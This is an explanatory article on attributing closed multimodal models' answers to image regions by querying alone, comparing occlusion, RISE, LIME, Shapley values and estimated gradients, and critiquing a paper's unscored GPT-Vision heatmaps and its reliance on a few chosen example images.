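# Explaining closed multimodal models from outside: whether black-box methods scale, and what a few example images can show

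## What does it mean to explain a model that can only be queried?

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, most often an image and a written prompt, and returns text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Many of the best known, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed models, meaning that outsiders can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the numbers learned in training), the gradients (how the output would shift with a tiny change to the input) or the activations (the intermediate values the network computes). Many standard tools for explaining a neural network need at least one of these. A black-box explanation method instead changes the input, runs the model again (each run is called a query), and infers from the change in output which parts of the input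 mattered.

### From a picture to a heatmap

A multimodal model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model encodes the image into a series of visual tokens, joins them to the text and predicts the next token. Each prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which makes a language model a classifier with a very large number of classes, as the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts it. In the post's example, the most likely next token after the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" was "No", at about 36%. A whole sentence is a series of these classifications, each depending on the image, the prompt and the words already written.

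To explain an answer, a researcher first picks a number to follow, called the target score, which is usually the probability of the answer or of one word in it. An attribution then scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that number, and a heatmap shows those scores over the picture. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. They point out that the format also assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse.

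The claim concerns one output for one input. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of two birds that an image classifier labelled "bird" at 100% and "person" at 39%. The two labels get different heatmaps, and the one for "person" mainly highlights the left-hand bird. A question about where the model "looks" in that photograph therefore has to specify the output.

### Four ways of probing

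The oldest procedure, occlusion, hides one region at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph while monitoring a classifier's output, to learn whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. At each position, the researcher subtracts the score with the square in place from the original score, as an appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) explains. A large drop means the hidden region was evidence for the class, while a rise means it may have been evidence for a competing class. The size of the square is a matter of judgement. The appendix tries widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chooses 35 as a fair compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. If either of two regions would be enough for the answer, hiding one changes nothing, so occlusion wrongly marks both as irrelevant.

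RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many regions at once and at random. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse grid of on and off cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount, darken the image wherever the mask is off, and record the target score. After thousands of masks, each pixel gets the average

S(pixel) ≈ Σ f(masked image) · M(pixel) / (N · E[M])

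where f is the target score, M the mask, N the number of masks and E[M] the average visibility of a pixel. Setting the smooth edges aside, this is the mean score over the masks that leave the pixel visible, which is how *Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates it. The masks are coarse for a reason. Switching single pixels on and off can swing a classifier's score erratically, and it leaves far too many combinations to sample.

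LIME takes the same kind of data and fits a simple model to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random subsets and query the classifier on each version. They then fit a linear model with one coefficient per patch, choosing the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a perturbed image, f(z) the real model's score, g(z) the linear model's guess, and π(z) a weight that shrinks as z departs from the original. A cap on the number of patches keeps the result readable. The coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only near this one image. Some behaviour is out of reach altogether: Ribeiro and colleagues give the case of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches could explain.

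Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the regions are the players and the target score is the payoff. Add the regions to an empty image one by one, note how much the score rises when region i arrives, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. In the formula that Lundberg and Lee (2017) use in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*,

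φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S runs over all sets of regions that leave out i, n is the number of regions, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the values must sum to the model's output; a missing region must get a value of zero; and if a change to the model makes a region matter more no matter which other regions are present, its value must not fall. They also show that LIME's regression recovers Shapley values when the weights π take a particular form. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) applies the method to models that answer in text, using segmented objects as the regions.

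Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and a model asked what game is going on answers "fetch". The probability of that answer is 0 for an empty image, 0.6 with only the dog, 0.1 with only the ball and 1.0 with both. Adding the dog first raises the probability by 0.6, and adding the ball then raises it by 0.4. In the other order, the ball raises it by 0.1 and the dog by 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives the dog (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 and the ball (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, which sum to the full score of 1.0.

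The other procedures turn the same four scores into different numbers:

| Procedure | Dog | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: full score minus score with the region hidden | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| RISE: mean score when the region is visible | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| LIME, with all four images weighted equally | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All four methods give the dog the highest score. They differ on the ball, mostly because of how they assign the 0.3 that appears only when the dog and ball are both visible. Occlusion credits the full 0.3 to each, so its column adds up to 1.3. Shapley values split it evenly. RISE gives the ball 0.55, largely because the dog is visible in half of the images that show the ball. LIME matches Shapley here only because the example has two regions and equal weights. LIME's actual weights favour images close to the original, which moves its scores towards occlusion's.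 So the same shade of red means different things on different methods' heatmaps, even when the methods work exactly as designed.

All of these procedures also have to fill the hidden region with something, such as grey, black, a blur or the average of the neighbouring pixels, so the model's output "without the dog" is always its output with that filler in place of the dog.

### Convincing and correct

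Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Papers on explanation often conflate the two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps the distinction and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone achieve their goal.

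Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. When this classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, a heatmap highlighting the ears and muzzle would seem plausible to most viewers, since a person would compare those features, but it would be wrong. The heatmap that LIME produced highlighted the snow. Of 27 people who saw the classifier's predictions, 10 trusted it before they saw such explanations and 3 did afterwards.

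Real explanation methods have produced heatmaps like the imagined one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test in which researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could do no better than guess. Most of the methods they tried, all of which used gradients from inside the network, still produced a sensible-looking map showing the shape of a zero, much like the map from a properly trained network.

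For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't involve human judgement. People who could tell whether a heatmap matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the heatmap. The objection also covers human-drawn labels, so a high overlap between a heatmap and the outline of the object is evidence only of plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a heatmap that correctly highlights the road scores lower because it extends outside the car. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They want faithfulness measured in degrees, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

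Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for evaluating heatmaps without human judgment. For the deletion score, they remove regions from the image in order of claimed importance, plot the target score against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve. If the heatmap ranks the regions correctly, the target score falls sharply early on and the area is small. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred image and restore the most important regions first, so a large area is good.

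Take the dog and the ball again, with a heatmap that ranks the dog first. The deletion curve starts at 1.0, drops to 0.1 when the dog is removed and reaches 0 when the ball is removed too. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.1)/2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.30. A heatmap that ranks the ball first produces the curve 1.0, 0.6, 0 and an area of 0.55, which is worse. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for RISE on the classifier ResNet50, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. These scores are imperfect because a half-erased picture can mislead a classifier, but they do test whether the parts a heatmap ranks highest matter most to the classifier's output.

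### Three things called "black box"

Every calculation so far has used a target score, but not every interface provides one. The phrase "black box" covers three levels of access. With score access, the caller can read the probability that the model gives to any chosen output. With label access, the caller learns only the predicted class. With text-only access, the caller gets generated text without probabilities. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use the phrase for all three in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, and they must substitute another number for the missing score in the label and text-only cases.

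Suppose the caller in the fetch example has label access, and some other answer overtakes "fetch" when only the ball is visible. The scores 0, 0.6, 0.1 and 1.0 become 0, 1, 0 and 1. The Shapley values are now 1 for the dog and 0 for the ball. The ball has dropped out of the explanation, even though adding it to the dog raised the probability from 0.6 to 1.0. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* warns that when a fixed class replaces probabilities, only changes in the most likely token show up, and the explanation gets rougher. With text-only access there may be no class either. The model might reply "fetch" to one version of the picture and "the dog is playing with its owner" to the next, and the caller has to decide how large a change that is.

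LIME can run on labels, since Ribeiro and colleagues define its target as a probability "or a binary indicator". Many other methods presented as black-box need probabilities. RISE treats the network as "a complete black box", yet its formula averages confidence scores. *UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what a vision model has learned about each class. It is meant for models behind an interface that reveals nothing of their architecture or training data, but it uses the classifier's output probabilities. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for small sets of decisive regions under what it calls a black-box, forward-only budget, and rates each candidate by a class probability or the probability of the answer token. These methods are all black-box if the term means only that a method never reads weights or gradients.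 Users of a commercial chat service might expect such methods to work there, but these services differ in whether they return any probabilities.

Methods that explain whole sentences need still more information from the model. Petsiuk and colleagues extend RISE to image captions by measuring the probability of the next word given a partial sentence and a masked image. They can use any sentence, and one of their heatmaps is for the word "white", which does not appear in the caption. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, use the same probability in a method called EAGLE. It searches for image regions that keep the probability of the chosen tokens high when only those regions are visible, and whose removal lowers it. For example, one caption describes a cat in a banana tree "with green bananas and leaves". To explain "bananas", EAGLE holds every earlier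 word of the caption fixed, masks part of the image, and measures the probability that "bananas" comes next.

The prefix has to stay fixed because the model may write a different sentence when the image is masked, and the position being explained would then no longer exist. The caller therefore has to make the model continue from words it might not have chosen, then read the probability of a token that may be far from the most likely. An interface that reports probabilities only for the words the model writes, or only for the top few candidates, is not enough. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on open models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5), where anyone who downloads the weights can do both. They also tested EAGLE with insertion and deletion scores computed from the same token probabilities, so the test needs the same access as the method.

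In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use stricter terms. They call methods that depend on the model's output scores "gray-box", reserve "black-box" for the case where only the output text is available, and describe attribution in that case as largely unexplored. They collect many prompts and responses from the closed model, train a second model to score how well a response fits a prompt, and use that second model to train a small network that picks out the influential sentences of a prompt. The method works only on text, and they present it as observational attribution, not causal modelling. Two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had already tried the harder case, in which the model takes in images and returns only text.

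## What was shown when a method tested on ImageNet was applied to GPT-Vision?

In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues published a method meant to recover a model's gradient from queries alone and use it in heatmap methods that normally need the model's weights. They first tested it on open image classifiers, where they could compute the true gradient and score the resulting heatmaps. They then applied it to what they called GPT-Vision, a version of GPT-4 that took in images and that OpenAI has since withdrawn. They presented the GPT-Vision heatmaps as a showcase of the method's "scalability" but did not score them, so it matters how much of what they measured on the classifiers carries over.

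### Estimating a gradient from queries

A gradient has one entry for every pixel value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 150,528 entries. Anyone with the weights can compute all of them in one backward pass, and the simplest gradient heatmap colours each pixel by the size of its entries. Without the weights, a caller could nudge one value at a time, which would take about 150,000 queries per image. Zhang and colleagues instead randomly nudge all the values at once and work out afterwards which nudges mattered.

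They make n copies of the image x, add fresh Gaussian noise zᵢ to each, query the model, multiply each noise pattern by the score that came back, and average:

gradient estimate = Σ f(x + zᵢ) · zᵢ / (n σ²)

where f is the target score and σ² the variance of the noise. They call this the likelihood-ratio method, because in its general form the noise enters through the derivative of its log-probability. For Gaussian noise that derivative is −z/σ², which gives the formula above.

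A toy image with two pixel values shows why it works. Suppose the score near this image is 0.5 + 0.2·z₁ + 0.1·z₂, where each noise value is +1 or −1 and so has variance 1. The four possible patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each score by the noise on the first value and averaging gives (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2, which is the slope for z₁. Doing the same with the noise on the second value gives (0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.1, the slope for z₂.

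With fewer copies, the estimates can be wrong in two ways. If the caller happens to draw only (+,+) and (+,−), the estimate for the first value is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, which still includes the constant 0.5 because the first sign was + both times. If the caller draws only (+,+) and (−,−), both estimates are (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, because the two values always changed together and each estimate includes both effects.

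For real models, which aren't linear, the average converges to the mean gradient over the noisy copies. This is close to the gradient at the original image only if the noise is small. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients over noisy copies of the image, and a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise both converge to this same mean gradient. So as the number of queries grows, the black-box estimate converges to a SmoothGrad map.

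### How rough the estimate is

The limit is a long way off. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues works out the variance of each product of score and noise for a roughly linear model. Dividing by nσ⁴ turns it into the variance of the estimate for pixel value i:

[ f(x)²/σ² + 2gᵢ² + Σ gₖ² over all other values k ] / n

where g is the true gradient. The first term is the error from the constant, and it grows as the noise shrinks. The last is the error from all the other pixel values moving at the same time.

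How much of the true gradient survives follows in a few steps. Leave out the first term, which a caller could mostly remove by subtracting the score of the clean image. Adding up the rest over all d pixel values gives a total squared error of about (d/n)·|g|², where |g| is the length of the true gradient. The estimate then has an expected squared length of about |g|²(1 + d/n), of which only |g|² belongs to the true gradient. The cosine similarity between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) is therefore about

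1 / √(1 + d/n)

With d = 150,528 and 1,000 copies, this is 1/√151.5, or 0.08. Zhang and colleagues measured 7.8%.

| Noisy copies | Cosine from the formula | Cosine measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 20.5% |

The close match at 1,000 copies is limited evidence for the formula, since the measured figures climb much more slowly after that. The omitted first term can't explain the slowdown, because it shrinks with n just as the rest does. More likely, the estimate converges to the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues list a noise variance of 1.0 among their settings, which is large on the usual pixel scales. If the accuracy test used it, the estimate was converging to the average gradient over badly degraded images, and extra copies don't bring that average any closer to the gradient at the clean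 image.

A separate measurement by a different group suggests that the formula gives at least the right order of magnitude. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) used the same kind of estimator to train a network with 3,274,634 weights, drawing 10,000 samples per step. The formula predicts a correlation of 5.5%, and they measured 3.9%. That was enough for the network to reach 96.99% accuracy on handwritten digits after 2,000 steps, against 98.69% with exact gradients. However, errors partly cancel across training steps, which can't happen in a heatmap made from a single estimate.

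Researchers in optimisation know this weakness well. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) describes the estimator as having high variance and scaling poorly with dimension. It uses a standard remedy, which is to query the model at x + z and x − z and work with the difference. This pairing removes the error from the constant but not the error from the other pixel values. Zhang and colleagues use a formula without pairing, and their remedy targets the error from the other pixel values.

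The method adds noise only inside a randomly chosen rectangle of the image. It then divides the sum by nqσ² instead of nσ², where q is the chance that a given pixel falls inside the rectangle. Pixels outside the rectangle don't change, so they contribute no error, and the last term of the variance falls to roughly q times its former size. Measured cosine similarity rose steadily from 14.8% for rectangles half the size of the image to 38.5% for rectangles a tenth of its size.

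The proof compares the two versions only when each pixel receives noise equally often. With blocks that cover a tenth of the image, that takes ten times as many queries. If the number of queries is fixed instead, each pixel gets a tenth as many noisy samples. For a linear model, this cancels the gain and makes the error from the constant ten times larger. The measured improvement must therefore come either from extra queries or from the fact that real classifiers aren't linear. The second is quite plausible, because noise over a whole photograph can make it unrecognisable, while a noisy patch leaves the rest recognisable and keeps the average gradient nearer the true one. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of queries behind the block figures, so we can't tell which explains the improvement.

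### Better scores than the true gradient

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that every classifier in the study labelled correctly. They made heatmaps for three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B), and computed deletion and insertion scores. They used four methods for turning gradients into a heatmap, each with true gradients and then with estimated ones. The plain method uses the gradient as it is. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and a variance version uses how much it varies across those copies. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points along a straight path from a baseline image, usually a blank one, to the real image, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

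These are the results for two of the classifiers, in percent. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

| Heatmap | ResNet-18 deletion | ResNet-18 insertion | ViT-B deletion | ViT-B insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 13.3 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 67.3 |
| Plain gradient, true | 15.7 | 58.2 | 18.3 | 65.2 |
| Plain gradient, estimated | 15.4 | 58.7 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
| SmoothGrad, true | 13.9 | 60.9 | 17.4 | 67.9 |
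| SmoothGrad, estimated | 12.4 | 61.3 | 16.6 | 68.3 |
| Integrated gradients, true | 11.9 | 62.2 | 15.1 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients, estimated | 10.3 | 64.8 | 14.3 | 72.5 |

The estimated gradient produced better maps than the true gradient in all 32 comparisons (four recipes, four classifiers, two scores). This is surprising because the estimate is mostly error. At a cosine similarity of 7.8%, about 0.6% of its squared length lies along the true gradient, and even at 38.5%, the share is only 15%.

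Zhang and colleagues reply that the noise has a smoothing effect, which relieves the "overfitting problem of gradients". Their argument has some support, because a map can score better by departing from the exact gradient. True gradients contain a lot of fine-grained speckle, and *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that removing it improves the maps. Filtering the high spatial frequencies out of a ResNet50's gradients raised the insertion score minus the deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients.

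But their filter removes speckle, and they tuned its cut-off on a separate set of images to maximise this same score. An estimate from a limited number of queries adds speckle, because its error is nearly independent from one pixel to the next. The smoothing is a property of the value the estimate would reach with unlimited copies.

The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues allows a rough check. If smoothing were the whole story, the plain recipe with estimated gradients should score about as well as SmoothGrad with true ones, because the first converges on the second and Zhang and colleagues set the noise variance to 1.0 for both. On DenseNet-121 the two are close, with deletion scores of 14.5 and 14.4. On the other three classifiers the estimated plain gradient stays nearer to the true plain gradient, as the table shows for ResNet-18 and ViT-B. The check is loose because noise confined to blocks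 smooths less than noise over the whole image. Still, the theorem gives no reason for an estimate to overtake the thing it converges on. Agarwal and colleagues also derive how many samples are enough for a given accuracy, and the number grows with ln d when gradients are available and with d ln d when they are not. (In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds.)

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) independently tested the same kind of estimator and got a different result. It used 5,000 queries per image and a version of the deletion score in which higher is better. When deleted pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with blurred ones, the raw estimated gradient scored 0.3806, below the 0.4003 for deleting pixels in random order. Too few queries can't be the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad with true gradients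 did no better, at 0.3781. Cai and Wunder attribute both failures to the gradient going flat where the classifier is already confident. The comparison was clearer when they replaced deleted pixels with random noise instead. True SmoothGrad scored 0.8557, well above random deletion at 0.7434, while the estimated gradient scored 0.7289, slightly below it.

Integrating along a path made the estimate usable. With blurred replacements, Cai and Wunder's black-box version of integrated gradients scored 0.7952 on ImageNet, ahead of RISE at 0.7659 but well behind integrated gradients with true gradients at 0.8805. It beat the true version on two sets of greyscale images with only 784 pixel values each. We would expect this pattern from the ratio d/n, since the formula gives a cosine of about 0.93 for 784 values and 5,000 queries, but about 0.13 for their ImageNet inputs. Zhang and colleagues also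 found the black-box version ahead at 150,528 values, which smoothing alone doesn't obviously explain. They report no spread over images or repeated runs.

This may be partly because a deletion score depends mostly on whether the map ranks broad areas correctly. Errors in neighbouring pixels tend to cancel over a large area, so a map can be almost entirely wrong pixel by pixel and still rank the dog above the grass. The scores also depend on the set-up. Muzellec and colleagues found that RISE, at 0.41, did better than every gradient method they tested, filtered or not. Zhang and colleagues found that it did worse than integrated gradients on all four classifiers, and they take this as a sign that gradients are the more direct signal. But in their results RISE also beats the estimated plain gradient in seven of eight comparisons. The methods may also have used different numbers of queries.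 RISE had 8,000 masks per image, while integrated gradients with 50 steps and 1,000 copies at each step would take 50,000 queries.

Zhang and colleagues also used their gradient estimates to craft images that fool classifiers, and they report higher success rates than competing methods achieved. None of their quantitative tests involved a model that writes text.

### Turning a written answer into a number

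The estimator multiplies noise by a score, but GPT-Vision did not return one. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the developer forum thread *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, said token probabilities were "currently not available on the gpt-4-vision-preview model". Zhang and colleagues therefore built two substitutes for the score.

The first uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of kinds. The prompt includes the image and asks the model to complete the sentence "The input image belongs to [MASK]" with a WordNet category. The target score is the number of links in the hierarchy between the model's answer and a category the researcher chose. For example, "dog" and "cat" are four links apart, by way of canine, carnivore and feline.

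The second substitute is for free-form answers. An open multimodal model acts as a surrogate, converting GPT-Vision's reply and a reference text into embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be similar when texts have similar meanings. The target score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Zhang and colleagues justify the surrogate by arguing that models trained on similar data usually have similar knowledge. They don't name the surrogate or test whether another would give the same map.

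The WordNet distance changes only in whole steps, and only when the noise changes the model's answer. If the model outputs "dog" for every noisy copy and the researcher's category is also "dog", every score is zero and so is the map. If the researcher's category is "cat" instead, every score is 4, and the formula multiplies each noise pattern by 4 and averages the results, which produces random speckle unrelated to the photograph. Subtracting the clean image's score would remove the speckle, but neither the formula nor the published pseudo-code includes that step. The embedding similarity changes whenever the wording changes, even if the answer stays the same, and it may be higher between "the left car" and "the right car" than between two phrasings of the same answer.

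With either substitute, the map shows which parts of the image move the reply towards or away from a text the researcher supplied, which may not be the answer the model gave.

### The GPT-Vision pictures

In one example, GPT-Vision is shown a picture of two cars and asked which is slower. It wrongly picks the left one. The heatmap, made with the embedding target, lies mostly on the left car, with almost nothing on the right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-Vision was confused because it "can not understand the concept of speed" well from the image.

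A simpler explanation is that the map highlights whichever car the reference text names. Suppose the reference was GPT-Vision's own answer, the left car. The most direct way to push the reply away from "the left car" is to add noise to that car, so the map would highlight it whatever the model knew about speed. A model that judged speed perfectly and chose the right-hand car could produce a similar map highlighting that car instead, and a viewer might well take that as a sign of understanding.

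Zhang and colleagues don't state the reference text for this picture. They say that, in general, they compare the reply with the correct answer, which here would be the right-hand car. If so, the more mundane explanation fails, because it predicts that the map would highlight the right side. But their own conclusion doesn't follow either. The map would mean that changes to the left car decide whether GPT-Vision answers correctly, which could happen if the model compares the two speeds and misreads a cue on one car.

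The best argument for their reading is that judging which car is slower requires looking at both, and the map shows only one. But the map is a rough estimate, and it could easily miss a weaker signal from the second car. Even a perfect heatmap would show only which parts of the image affect the score, not which concept the model applied there. LIME's patches likewise couldn't explain the "retro" label on a sepia photograph.

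Zhang and colleagues do not report several simple checks that would have helped. One could keep the photograph and ask which car is on the left, or which is red. If the map stays on the car that the answer names, it is tracking the name. One could also mirror the photograph, or recompute the map with the other car in the reference text.

Zhang and colleagues' next set of pictures comes close to the last check. Each picture contains at least two objects, and they use the WordNet target, naming first one object and then the other. They report that the maps explain the decision, especially the difference between a cat and a dog. Naming a different object therefore does move the map, which gives some support to the more mundane explanation of the two cars.

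The cat and dog maps are also less independent than they look. If GPT-Vision answers "dog" for some noisy copies and "cat" for the rest, the distance to "dog" is 0 or 4 and the distance to "cat" is 4 or 0. The two always sum to 4. One falls exactly when the other rises, so apart from random error the second map is the first with its signs reversed. Two maps that highlight different animals are then a single observation shown twice. (If the model sometimes gives other answers, the link is looser.)

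In a picture with many sheep, the map covers only some of them, and in one with an apple, it covers only part of the apple. Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing sheep to the map, which they say cannot capture every target in a complex scene. They attribute the missing part of the apple to GPT-Vision, which they say relies on local features and fails to take in global structure. But they report nothing that shows, for either picture, whether the map missed regions the model used or the model used only part of the target. A third possibility for the sheep is that any one of them is enough for the answer, which also causes problems for occlusion.

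An appendix adds six images in two groups, again with the WordNet target. For the first group, Zhang and colleagues named the correct category, and the maps mostly highlight what they regard as the most distinctive part, such as the heads of African grey parrots. For the second group, they picked a wrong category at random and used the method to explain it. When a house is explained as a church, the map highlights an extra region in the sky above it, which they interpret as the model simulating the top of the church. They give a similar interpretation for a tree explained as a banana, based on a sharp shape at the top that trees and bananas share. They conclude from these examples that a model needs to consider global structure to make reliable predictions.

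It is legitimate to make a heatmap for a label the model didn't choose. RISE made one for "person" on a photograph of two birds, and that map was based on a real probability. With GPT-Vision, the constant distorts the map most when the label is wrong. If the model keeps answering "house", the distance to "church" stays fixed above zero, and the uncorrected formula adds speckle in proportion to that distance. A patch in an empty sky could be only speckle. One could check by repeating the estimate with fresh noise to see whether the patch returns, or by painting a steeple there to see whether the answer changes.

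These deliberately wrong labels serve as an unintended control. If the map for a randomly chosen label also seems to make sense, then the fact that maps for correct labels make sense is only weak evidence that they are faithful. A highlight on a parrot's head is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, meaning that people find it convincing, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

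The demonstration shows that the procedure can produce a map for a model that returns only text. In at least one picture, naming a different object moves the map to where a person would expect. The accuracy figures don't transfer to GPT-Vision, because the measured tests used probabilities from classifiers that had every image right, while the GPT-Vision pictures used coarser targets and, for the cars, a wrong answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could compute the cosine with GPT-Vision's true gradient. Zhang and colleagues could have plotted a deletion curve by measuring the WordNet distance as regions were removed, but they report no score of any kind for GPT-Vision. They also don't state which version of the procedure made these maps or how they chose the pictures, and a handful of chosen pictures can't give a success rate.

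The missing scores can no longer be measured on the same model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down its GPT-4 vision preview models on 6 December 2024 and recommended GPT-4o as the replacement. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

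## What can a few example images establish?

Demonstrations like the GPT-Vision pictures are common in research on explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at a major computer science conference between 2014 and 2020. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. One in five tested the method with users. (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts that last share at only 0.7%, probably because it counted a different set of papers.)

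Whether a few examples are enough depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Are a few chosen pictures enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure runs on this model | One output | Yes |
| The model sometimes behaves this way | One case, confirmed by an experiment | Yes, with the experiment |
| A universal claim is false | One counterexample | Yes |
| The method works on most images | A success rate on randomly drawn images | No |
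| One method beats another | Both methods on the same images, often hundreds | No |
| The result holds for other models | The same measurement on those models | No |

The GPT-Vision pictures are enough to show that the procedure runs. Using heatmaps to show that a model sometimes behaves in a certain way also requires evidence that the heatmaps are accurate.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a good example of the extra work. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with full access to its internals. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and they found internal features that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment on one prompt is good evidence that the model can get from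 a city to a capital by way of the state, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

Refuting a universal claim is easier. One sensible-looking heatmap from a network trained on random labels, like the zero that Chaszczewicz describes, refutes the claim that a network must have learned something to produce sensible heatmaps.

Examples from one dataset are a poor guide to what happens on other data, even within one model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT. In one dataset, the top sentences strongly suggested that the neuron responded to song titles, but the top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia had nothing to do with them. Many other neurons behaved the same way, and the paper advises researchers to repeat such experiments on several datasets.

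### What examples are good for

Some of the most useful findings about models began with someone looking at a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues' heatmap of a husky in snow suggests changing the background to see whether the label changes, an experiment that an average deletion score over a thousand images would not suggest. Pictures also show how a method fails. A low average could mean that the maps are slightly off everywhere, or that they are good for single objects and useless for crowds, and a reader could tell which from a few failures shown in full. For most people, a worked example is also the quickest way to understand what a method does.

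Even critics such as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) grant much of this. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they call intuition essential for building understanding and say they would prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one, other things being equal. Lindsey and colleagues go further and think qualitative case studies are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible.

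That argument works for them partly because they describe how they selected their cases. They report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample of successes. In a study of how the model writes rhyming couplets, they also report signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined. Without those numbers, a reader couldn't tell from the case studies whether the method works almost always or almost never.

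### Six out of six

Suppose a researcher draws six images at random and the method works on all of them, by a criterion fixed beforehand. If the true failure rate is q, this happens with probability (1 − q)⁶. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

A method that fails on 39% of images would still get six out of six right one time in twenty, so six successes rule out only failure rates above 39% at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula for the same problem in medicine, where doctors want to know how common adverse events might be after a small trial has produced none.

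| Random images, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 images, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of images.

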